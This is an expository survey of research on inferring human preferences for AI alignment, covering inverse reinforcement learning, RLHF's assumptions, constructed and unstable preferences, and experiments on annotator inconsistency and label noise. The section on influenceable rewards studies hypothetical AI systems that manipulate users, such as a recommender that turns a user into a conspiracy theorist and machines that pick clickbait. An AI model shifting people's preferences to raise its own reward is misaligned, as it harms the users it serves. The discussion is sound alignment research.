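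Steinhardt and Evans's main example is Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last one. Writing takes 1 unit of effort, and the machine has to estimate how much finishing is worth to her. They ran the inference with two models. One assumed that Alice was rational apart from random slips. After six days of waiting, it implied with great confidence that finishing was worth less to her than the effort. When she finally wrote the paper, the estimate only returned to about where it had started, because the model treated the whole sequence as noise. The other model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give the present far more weight than even the near future, and it never implied with any confidence that she didn't care about finishing.

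Someone can care about finishing a task and still put it off. Suppose Alice has a paper to write. The effort counts as 1 against writing it, and finishing is worth 2.7 to her, a benefit that comes the day after she writes. She divides each value by 1 plus the number of days until it arrives. Writing today then looks worth 2.7/2 − 1 = 0.35, and writing tomorrow looks worth 2.7/3 − 1/2 = 0.40, so she waits. The next day she makes the same comparison and waits again. On the last day her only alternative is to get nothing, so she writes. Until then she behaves like someone who doesn't value the paper at all, even though finishing it is worth nearly three times the effort to her.

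A model can predict a person's behavior well and still be wrong about her values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behavior correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes her goal could reach 100%, but a few small errors elsewhere would make it less accurate than the first. An engineer who chose the more accurate model would then get her values badly wrong.

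The natural reply is to use a richer model of human error, such as the discounting model used for Alice. That works when the designer knows which error to expect. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Steinhardt and the AI researcher Paul Christiano for the worry that the designer will leave out an important bias. Christiano wrote about the subject in his 2015 post *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*.

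Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied mathematically how wrong a model of human behavior can be before the reward inferred from it is useless, first in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and then in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). An error in the discount factor illustrates the problem. Suppose a person multiplies a reward by 0.9 for every step she has to wait, and is indifferent between a small prize now and a prize worth 10 in twenty steps. The small prize is then worth 10 × 0.9²⁰, or about 1.2. A machine that assumes a factor of 0.95 will put it at about 3.6, so an error of 0.05 in the discount factor roughly triples the inferred value.

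### Three explanations of the same behaviour

A machine might learn a person's errors and her reward together, instead of starting with a list of biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They call whatever turns a reward into behaviour a planner, which includes all of a person's reasoning, good and bad. They assume that the machine is given what she would do in every situation, so further observation adds nothing and the machine only has to split her behaviour into a planner and a reward.

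Take a woman who buys coffee every morning. Each of these pairs fits everything she does, at the coffee counter and everywhere else.

| Planner | Reward | What a machine would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| She always does what gives the most reward. | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly rational and needs no correction. |
| She always does what gives the least reward. | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | She gets everything wrong, and it should stop her buying coffee. |
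| She follows a fixed habit, whatever the reward. | 0 for everything | Nothing matters to her. |

A machine can fit any reward function to a person's behaviour by pairing it with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that behaviour.

Inverse reinforcement learning also had milder ambiguities. For example, watching the coffee buyer on a day without coffee would show whether she likes tea, provided she acts optimally. But Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity remains however many situations the machine observes.

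It can also lead to high regret, which is the gap between the reward the machine could have obtained and the reward it got. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible. Take any reward R and its reverse, −R. Whatever the machine gains under one it loses under the other, so its two regrets always add up to the full distance between the best and worst results, and at least one of them must be half that distance or more.

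When several explanations fit the facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the person's behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. A short program can build each of the three pairs in the table from that description, so all three are close to the minimum length and a preference for simplicity favours them.

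A believable account of the coffee buyer might be that she likes coffee, hates queues and underestimates how long they take. It would have to specify how far she falls short of her own wishes in every situation, and that takes extra information. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the believable account is probably longer than the absurd ones, though they offer this step as a conjecture. Its mirror image, with planner and reward both reversed, costs only two more minus signs. Simplicity can't settle whether she likes coffee and seeks it out, or hates it and is perversely bad at avoiding it. (All these comparisons assume a reasonable programming language, since one could always invent a language in which the believable account happened to be short.)

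Armstrong and Mindermann cite decision research to argue that people have no simple procedure for judging rationality. In a 1974 study they cite, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a problem with gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. They also cite Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's study of prices and social security numbers as an example of a bias. They argue that a complete planner would have to specify how strongly the digits affect the price of chocolate, and why they affect the price of wine less. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec had suggested that students might have no exact price for the digits to distort. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not settle which reading is right. It shows that even if every person has a reward, it cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

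"Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" (2018) argues that inferring what people want from their behavior requires "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Nearly everyone would reject the claim that a woman buying coffee gets every choice wrong. But when a gambler chooses one bet and puts a higher price on another, nobody has found a shared assumption that settles whether the choice or the price is the mistake. An engineer who builds such an assumption into a machine is deciding for her which bet she prefers.

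### Does the person know what she wants?

Even a perfect account of human error would not help someone who had yet to work out her own reward. In an assistance game, the human knows θ, which represents what she wants. Real people have clear preferences about familiar situations, but those preferences may conflict or not apply in unfamiliar ones. Suppose a machine asks a man what he really wants, and he answers "money" and says he is sure when asked. A machine that assumes he knows θ now has no reason to ask again and tries to make him rich. A machine that treats his answer as one fragment of what he cares about would ask whether he would still want the money if he couldn't spend it and everyone despised him. If he ever has a θ, it will come from putting such fragments together.

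A defender of assistance games can keep θ, the fixed parameter that defines a person's reward, and assume that the person knows it only imperfectly. The machine then has a reason to keep asking questions. This repair is adequate if the person would arrive at the same θ whatever the order of the questions. But Johnson, Häubl and Keinan found that changing the order in which people considered reasons for keeping or selling a mug changed the prices they put on it. If the person's preferences also depend on order, a machine that chooses which hypothetical cases to ask about helps to determine θ, and neither the machine nor the person has a pre-existing θ to check the result against.

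Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind commercial chatbots, rests on similar assumptions. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the origins of RLHF's ideas and numbers its assumptions. Assumption 1 is that human preferences and goals exist, and Assumption 2 is that "any and all" of them can be quantified and measured. Two more are that a higher measured reward means better behaviour and that a best solution exists.

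Lambert and colleagues think RLHF inherited these assumptions along with its mathematics. Engineers developed the mathematics of reinforcement learning for control problems where everyone agrees on what success is, such as running a machine on as little energy as possible. RLHF applies it to conversation, where people disagree about what success is. Lambert and colleagues also point to economists who never accepted the assumptions. Albert Hirschman wrote in 1984 that people have preferences over their own preferences, which makes any simple measurement doubtful. On their reading, Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast (2014) went further and treated preferences mainly as a researcher's tool for indirectly capturing habits, norms, duties and legal constraints.

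An engineer could accept all this and reply that a reward function is a useful summary, whether or not anything in people's heads corresponds to it. Lambert and colleagues come close to this position. They prefer the term "reward model" because it describes how engineers use the model, as a training target, and doesn't imply an accurate picture of human values. The reply is strong where people's answers largely agree, since the summary then loses little. It is weaker where answers depend on the question, as the casino players' did.

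In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues set out a research programme for reward modelling and described their approach as neutral between ethical views and between users' preferences, given enough feedback. Lambert and colleagues respond that the organisation building the product is then responsible for whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them. If people form their preferences while giving feedback, the organisation is also responsible for the form of the questions, because a different form might have produced a different reward.

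### Replacing preferences with roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject a broader "preferentist" approach that they find in inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF. They break it into four claims: people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, rational agents maximise expected utility, an AI serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and an AI serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences. Against the first claim, they argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not fundamental. Like Krantz, they also think that some values have no common scale.

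Some of the proposed alternatives would still have a machine infer a person's utilities, but would improve how it does so. Where a person has no exact utility, the machine could record a range. For the council representative, it would keep every habitat weight from 0.4 to 0.7 and leave riverbank plans A and B unranked, but it could still recommend the compromise plan.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other. They propose that a general assistant instead follow the standards that suit its role, as a good human assistant does, and that everyone with a stake negotiate those standards. A standard for planning advisers might require the machine to tell the representative that her answer depends on how it asks, and forbid it to choose a question in order to get a particular plan approved. People who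 disagree about how much weight to give habitat could accept both rules.

The rules would still leave the choice of plan to the council, which may be as it should be. The negotiators have probably never considered how a planning assistant should behave, so the meeting where they agree on its duties will help form their opinions, just as meetings with an analyst helped form residents' valuation of a polluted lake. Role-based standards make it easier to identify who should judge whether a preference was constructed well, but those judges may not have had views before the meeting, and a differently run meeting might have led to a different agreement.

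### Rewards that the machine can change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) showed that a machine may have no clear goal even if a person has a definite reward function at every moment and the machine knows it perfectly, because the machine's actions can change the function. Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the paper, were two of the people who had introduced the assistance game.

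Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- a set of states of the world;
- a set Θ of the person's possible cognitive states, which cover her preferences, beliefs and moods;
- a set of actions for the machine;
- a rule giving the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the machine's action;
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state θ.

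The model departs from the assistance game in its fourth part, which lets the machine's action alter θ. Each version of the person can also evaluate every event, including those that happen while she has a different θ. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best according to every version of herself she could become.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who may or may not become a conspiracy theorist. At first he rates being shown conspiracy material at −100. Once it has persuaded him, he rates it at +100. A machine that adds up his ratings as he gives them counts −100 once and +100 at every later step, so n steps of conspiracy material total 100(n − 2). If doing nothing is worth zero, showing him the material scores higher from the third step on, even though his original self would have been appalled at the result. Carroll and colleagues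 argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over time have much the same objective.

A machine that judges everything by Bob's original preferences will leave him alone if he starts out sceptical. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when it learns his reward, it will keep him one, and pull him back if he starts to have doubts. In a second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A machine that serves his original ambition will coax him into poetry and hold him there, unhappy throughout, and so cause a change in his preferences when it was supposed to ignore such changes.

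Shortening the machine's planning horizon so that it has no time to benefit from changing people doesn't reliably help. Clickbait brings immediate reward but reduces trust later, so a machine that looks only one step ahead will choose it even though a more far-sighted machine would not.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight criteria for what the machine should aim at.

| Criterion | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
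|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each moment | It pays to make her easier to please. |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | It ignores any objection she had earlier. |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | It can lock her in, or make her later self miserable. |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the machine | The machine can't help her improve on that course, and may still influence her. |
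| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the machine leaves the natural course of her preferences unchanged | It may allow little except inaction. |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | The machine is less capable and may still choose clickbait. |
| Privileged reward | One evaluation that the designer treats as correct | Someone has to pick it. |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that the machine could bring about | Inaction may be the only option that passes. |

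Under ParetoUD, one of their own proposals, the machine first rules out any policy that some version of the person would rate below doing nothing. It then picks a policy for which no other remaining policy would be better for one version without being worse for another. In Bob's case, the first step rules out everything except doing nothing.

In this scheme, the privileged reward covers idealised preferences, meaning what a person would want after correcting her errors. Carroll and colleagues include Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of coherent extrapolated volition here, along with attempts to remove cognitive biases from inferred rewards. The latent preferences of welfare economics would also belong here. Idealising preferences answers many complaints about careless or ill-informed choices, but it doesn't settle who is entitled to decide which correction is right, and two careful corrections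 of the same person's preferences may disagree. Derek's case adds a practical problem, because even if his ambition is the correct reward, pursuing it turns him into someone who rejects it.

The mathematics can't settle whether the influence is welcome. Carroll and colleagues point out that an example can be retold with the same numbers so that the influence looks welcome. If the example involved piano practice instead of conspiracy material, and a child hated it for a week and then loved it, few parents would object to a teacher who persisted.

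These examples are tiny and invented, so they show that each criterion can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also note that people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which of those wishes count, and they hope machines can learn to make the same kind of acceptable compromises.

Their objection is narrower than the one from decision research. It drops the assumption that the reward function is stable but still assumes that one exists, since Bob has a complete reward function at every step. Their references include Parfit and economists who wrote about changing tastes, but have no entries under Slovic, Lichtenstein or Payne. Their model can still represent a constructed preference if asking a question counts as one of the machine's actions. Asking the council representative to choose would move her habitat weight to 0.7, and asking her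 to match would move it to 0.4. Neither plan A nor plan B would then be best under both weights.

### Limits on how far a machine may move someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the older research, citing Slovic's 1995 article, the volume he edited with Lichtenstein, and the 1998 review by Bettman, Luce and Payne. From these and many other sources they derive three axioms: preferences come in layers, from passing urges to lifelong values; they change over time; and people construct them through interaction. Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting a preference is "itself an intervention" in how it forms, an effect the AI models had left out.

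Their formal model therefore has a separate term, the "interaction structure", for how the machine presents information, frames options and asks for input. At each step, the state of the world, the person's preferences θ and her beliefs all depend on their previous values, the machine's action and the interaction structure. Asking her to choose between options can thus lead to a different θ than asking her to price them, whereas a standard reward model treats both answers as measurements of the same quantity.

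Since influence is unavoidable, Kanwal and Tran want to limit it. They propose five constraints on what a machine may do while it tries to make someone's life go well:

- Inner coherence: it should not set a person's urges, goals and values against each other beyond some tolerance.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back at the end, she should not regret the course events took by more than some tolerance.
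- Bounded influence: it should not move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate, where those beliefs affect what she wants.
- Empowerment: the less certain it is of her preferences, the more it should keep her options open.

Some of these safeguards depend on each other. Bob would pass the test of reflective endorsement once he had been converted, so protecting him depends on the limits on influence and false belief.

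*Constructive Alignment* defines influence by comparing a machine's policy π with a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

where d is a measure of distance and E[θ_t] is the person's expected preference state at time t under each policy. The sum of Δ(t) over all steps must stay within a budget B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a maximum δ. Suppose the council representative would have kept a habitat weight of 0.50 if she had only read a leaflet, and that three meetings with an assistant take her to 0.52, 0.56 and 0.60. The gaps are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10, or 0.18 in all. With a budget of 0.20 and a maximum of 0.08, she is within the total, but the third meeting breaks the limit.

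The formula also has gaps. Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum to limit the speed of change, but Δ(t) measures distance from the baseline. An assistant that moved her to 0.58 at the first meeting and kept her there at the second would satisfy both limits. Because the formula compares averages, it can also miss polarisation entirely. An assistant equally likely to push her to 0.3 or to 0.7 would leave the expected weight at 0.50 and so have a measured influence of zero.

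Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD as so cautious that it would often recommend doing nothing. That is fair in Bob's case but not in every case. If the council will adopt riverbank plan B unless the machine acts, ParetoUD would recommend the compromise plan, which scores higher than plan B at both of the representative's weights. Kanwal and Tran's own proposal still has the machine try to maximise something nobody observes, the person's "true experienced well-being", which includes the satisfaction of her preferences. A person might have a true level of well-being without having a ranking of her options, but a machine that estimates it from her behaviour and answers faces the access problem again.

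The hardest choice is the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a machine that teaches with a human tutor. In other settings they suggest the baseline might be minimal intervention, though they accept that this is wrong for someone whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. For the council representative, even minimal intervention is ambiguous. An assistant that leaves her at 0.7 has had no influence if the baseline is a plain choice between the plans, but has moved her by 0.3 if the baseline is a matching question. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the distance measure and the tolerances open and describe them as partly moral decisions. Until someone else sets them, a company that adopts these limits will decide for itself how far its product may change what its customers want.

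## Tests on the people who supply feedback to AI systems, 2022–2026

The psychologists' experiments mostly used gambles, noises and household goods. Since 2022, a few researchers have also tested the annotators whose judgements train AI systems, to see whether their answers look like reports of preferences they already have.

### Scoring replies or choosing between them

An annotator can score replies one at a time or pick the better of two. The students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments judged bets in both ways, first choosing between them and later pricing each one separately.

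Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, examined the usual way of comparing programs that write text, which is to average crowdworkers' ratings of samples. They pointed out that the averages reflect an annotator's preferences only if she satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that whole-number scales can mislead even then. Suppose she has a definite utility for every story, a number from 0 to 5, which she rounds up to give a rating. Every story by program X is worth 3.0 to her. Half of program Y's stories are worth 2.1 and half 3.1, for an average of 2.6. Her ratings average 3 for X and 3.5 for Y, so they favour Y although she prefers X.

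Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had 90 crowdworkers read stories by a human and by four versions of the language model GPT-3. The workers rated the stories on a five-point scale and also estimated the probability that one writer was better than another. Based on earlier research, the researchers expected five results, such as each version of GPT-3 beating the next smaller one. The probability estimates matched all five, while the ratings matched only two.

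That is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody knew what these particular annotators preferred. The two questions also weren't equivalent, since someone can like most of a writer's stories and still think him the worse writer because a few are dreadful.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also account for people who change their minds as they read more, by counting an annotator as a new agent each time her estimate changes. This keeps every agent's preference fixed by definition, but a company training a model on her answers still has to decide which of her estimates to trust.

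Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, came closer to testing procedure invariance by collecting both ratings and choices for the same replies. Annotators rated single replies from 1 to 7 and separately picked the better of two, or called them equal. The researchers then used the ratings to infer which reply in each pair was preferred. The inferred preferences differed from the annotators' direct judgments in 58% of 500 comparisons.

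Most of these disagreements could involve ties rather than reversals. A pair counts as inconsistent if both replies get a 6 and the annotator then picks one of them. About 80% of replies were rated above 4, so ties were probably common. Answers picked at random from "first", "second" and "equal" would disagree 67% of the time. Annotators using the same method also disagreed with each other often. A fourth annotator's choice matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called the replies equal.

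Inconsistent answers were more common when the two replies seemed close in quality, as would be expected from random error. But Bansal and colleagues also found signs of a systematic difference. In some comparisons, annotators rated the denser reply higher but chose the more accurate one. This resembles the prominence effect, in which people give extra weight to the more important feature when choosing.

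The method also affected which AI system looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, using an AI annotator to get enough data, and used each to select the best of several replies. When people judged the results by choosing, the system trained on choices improved on the original model by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the improvements were 4 and 5 points respectively. A company with these results would conclude that choices make much better training data only if it had also tested with choices.

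### Beliefs about the machine

An annotator's answer can also depend on how capable she thinks the machine is. Suppose a self-driving car can take a cliff road that saves ten minutes or a slower road inland. She values each minute saved at 1 and a fall at −100. If she thinks the car has a 98% chance of staying on the cliff road, the cliff road is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8 to her. If she thinks the chance is 85%, the road is worth −6.5. Her values are the same in both cases, but she would choose the cliff road only in the first.

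Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether seeing a simulated car drive well or badly affected people's preferences about how it should drive. One group of 46 people first watched it drive well, a second group of 46 watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group of 46 saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared faster driving with more cautious driving. Those who had seen the crash leaned more towards caution than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no introductory video. The analysis kept only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

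The results of this experiment can be explained without constructed preferences, since a person with fixed values should want a bad driver to be more careful. But a reward model that ignores her beliefs will infer her values incorrectly, much as a machine would be wrong about what a man wants if he walked to a closed café and it assumed he knew the opening hours.

### People who answer without an opinion

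Some annotators may have no opinion to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same political questions at different times, their answers were often only loosely related. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The council representative who settles on a habitat weight during an interview is drawing on her concern for birds and budgets, whereas someone who gives a non-attitude has nothing relevant to draw on.

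Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers have worked hard on combining annotators' preferences without first checking that the annotators' answers are preferences. In their notation, an annotator's preference about an item can be 0, 1 or ∅, where ∅ means she has none. A standard reward model does not represent ∅ and treats every answer as evidence about a score.

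Researchers looked for inconsistent answers in two public datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains 0-to-100 ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot are. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

| Dataset | Pairs compared | Inconsistent pairs | Median annotator's own rate |
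|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs one counts. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold but far more pairs, 54.9% were inconsistent.

Someone with perfectly stable preferences would also produce many of these differences. PRISM's annotators scored replies, and in 70 of the 136 inconsistent pairs the prompts were identical but the replies were not, so a person with stable preferences could score a good reply 80 and a bad one 40. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. In four of the seven, Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged one prompt more harmful than the other.

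They considered the remaining three pairs equivalent in meaning.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Looking for weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

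For the app, more than a fifth of people gave the two wordings very different ratings, but the averages hardly moved, so some people must have rated the second wording higher and others lower. Noise could explain that, but it is a poor explanation for the reactor prompts, where the average fell by 15 points and one person went from 100 to 0. The first reactor prompt mentioned ignoring alarms, while the second mentioned maximising power output. People may have reacted to the surface wording, as Ghafouri and colleagues think, or some may have taken the second prompt for a genuine engineering question.

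### The same greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

One can always argue that two similar prompts differ in meaning. To avoid this problem, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM data to cases where one person had scored the same reply to the same prompt from the same model more than once. They found 44 cases with scores at least 15 points apart and sorted them into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example |
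|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | One person scored a routine greeting, in reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100. |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54. It could seem balanced or evasive. |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1, probably because the annotator misread it once. |
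| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85. |

The annotator's three scores for the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" cover nearly the whole scale, and no difference in wording can explain the spread. She might have had reasons, since the reply is good but dull, and she may have compared it with whatever she had just read. Even so, a company can't tell from any of the three scores how much she values a greeting.

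The classification is less reliable than the scores. The researchers called a case a non-attitude largely when they couldn't think of a preference that would explain it. This rule made it very likely that cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges would be put in that category, and all 18 were. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores.

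The sample of 44 cases left out everyone who gave consistent scores, so the 25 non-attitudes don't mean that 57% of all annotations reflect no real opinion. The sample also offers little support for the researchers' claim that these failures are common in the judgements about values that matter most for AI, because only four cases involved contested values. Another 26 involved facts or routine exchanges, some of which, such as greetings, matter little for training a chatbot.

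### Does filtering remove noise or careful judges?

Ghafouri and colleagues' most important result for safety concerns judgements of harm. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated for each annotator

inconsistency ratio = (variance of her ratings within a theme) / (expected variance of an equally large random set of her ratings).

A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do overall. The half of annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the other half. Filtering out annotators with high ratios changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If the ratio measures unreliability, companies that keep every annotator are training their models to be too permissive.

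However, the ratio compares ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of the same prompt. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a request for safety advice to a request for dangerous instructions. A strict annotator rates all five at 95 but gives low ratings to harmless topics, so her ratio is near zero. A more discriminating annotator rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If her other ratings are just as spread out, her ratio is about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues would read as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Filtering would keep the first annotator and remove the second, which would raise the average harm rating even though neither had contradicted herself.

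The simpler 15-point test has a related flaw. Someone who rates everything near the top of the scale always passes it, because her scores can't differ by much. The ratio corrects for this if she is strict about everything, but not if she is strict only about topics that sound dangerous.

In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent ones changed it on 11. Almost any change of panel will alter some close verdicts, since a small shift in opinion can reverse the verdict on a prompt that 52% of people call harmful. Measuring how much inconsistency contributed would require removing the same number of annotators at random and counting the changed verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators would produce a better reward model.

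### Noise, inattention and clear-cut cases

Defenders of current practice can reply that random errors average out over many annotators, and that richer statistical models can handle the rest. Economists had made a similar case about gambles. Ghafouri and colleagues partly agree. They think it can be reasonable to train on a weak preference when someone picks reply A over reply B in 75% of contexts. But they argue that a noise model with more parameters would still treat a missing preference as a weak one. They would exclude non-attitudes, ask more carefully where people construct preferences, and fix the task where people misunderstand it. They also say that ordinary noise would not push harm ratings in one direction, but that argument depends on the ratio.

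A few careless annotators probably don't explain the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and score unambiguous items consistently. Age, income, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, and the annotators did not divide into good and bad groups. Most people could still be careless occasionally, and it is easy to score a greeting without thinking.

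Ghafouri and colleagues want to keep using human feedback. They think many comparisons reflect stable preferences, especially when one reply is clearly better, and that comparing two concrete texts is often easier than answering the kind of political question Converse studied. They have doubts about judgements on topics such as political neutrality, emotional support and controversial advice.

They recommend that companies show each annotator 5–8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between, and let annotators answer "unsure". For a job of 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to the $5,000 cost.

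### Failing to notice a swapped choice

Annotators may also lose track of a choice they made seconds earlier. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues had people choose between faces and then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and confidently explained choices they had never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

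Wu repeated the experiment with chatbot replies. Each of 50 online participants compared 20 pairs and picked the better reply in each. For some pairs, the next page then showed a single reply under a heading that said the participant had selected it, and asked for reasons. Four times per person, it was the reply she had rejected. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. Their written reasons fell into four groups:

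- In 18 cases (9%), the participant said that this was not the reply she had chosen.
- In 69 cases (34.5%), her reasons fitted the reply she had really chosen.
- In 42 cases (21%), her reasons fitted the substitute.
- In 71 cases (35.5%), her reasons were too vague to fit either, such as "Good response. I like it".

People clearly defended the option swapped in for their choice in only about a fifth of cases. In more than a third, their reasons still reflected their original choice. Some may have noticed the swap and kept quiet, since nine people who had reported no swaps described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards.

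The software also recorded each choice before the swap, so all 200 records matched what participants had chosen. A reward model trained on them would have learned from the right labels. In ordinary annotation, nobody swaps the replies. A person can pick the better of two unfamiliar paragraphs for a good reason and forget a moment later which one it was. Wu's experiment shows that people remember such choices poorly, which does not make the labels wrong.

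Other research that Wu cites is more relevant to stability. Swapping faces influenced people's later choices, and secretly reversing their answers to a political survey shifted how they intended to vote. Telling people what they prefer can apparently change their preferences. An assistant that wrongly summarises a user's earlier wishes might have the same effect, although Wu did not test that.

### How a reward model can lose half its signal unnoticed

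Wu then tested the effect of wrong labels by swapping the preferred and rejected replies in a random fraction of 160,800 comparisons published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In a small reward model, the signal, meaning the average gap in score between the preferred and rejected replies, halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong. In a larger model, it halved when 32.6% were wrong. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred reply scores higher, fell much less. In the smaller model it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

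The Bradley–Terry formula accounts for much of this. Suppose annotators prefer reply A to reply B in 90% of comparisons, so the fitted gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If someone swaps 20% of the labels at random, A wins

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

of the time, and the gap falls to ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. The gap has roughly halved, but A still scores higher, and accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher. With enough data, random swaps don't change the order until they reach half of all labels.

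Losing half the signal is therefore harmful, but less so than it sounds. When Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies, the benefit shrank as the share of wrong labels rose, and vanished at 50%. The corrupted models' scores for the chosen replies kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so a company looking only at those scores would have seen steady improvement. Errors did far more damage when Wu concentrated them on the pairs with the smallest gaps, where people are likely to waver.

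These results don't measure how many labels are wrong in practice. The 91% is the share of swaps that went unreported, not an error rate for labels. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%, but some of that disagreement may reflect real differences in taste.

### Telling a missing preference from a weak one

Of these results, only the contradictory scores for identical replies are evidence about existence, the claim that people have a ranking before anyone asks them. The comparisons of ratings with choices, and of one wording with another, are evidence only about invariance.

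Even repeating questions does not reliably distinguish a weak preference from no preference. Someone who picks A over B 75% of the time will give the same answer twice with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Someone with no preference who answers at random will do so half the time. Over 20 repeated pairs, the first person matches her earlier answers 12.5 times on average and the second 10 times, but the second will still match 13 or more about 13% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator and treat agreement near 50% as a sign of non-attitudes. That is enough to catch people who answer at random, but it will misclassify many who have weak preferences.

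High agreement doesn't prove that a measurement is valid. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will be consistent, but a reward model that combines their scores will mix answers to different questions.

### How much training still depends on these answers

Developers increasingly train models in ways that need fewer human opinions. They use feedback from other AI models, and verifiable rewards, which come from checks such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human preference data may become less important, but say it remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. They do not estimate its share.

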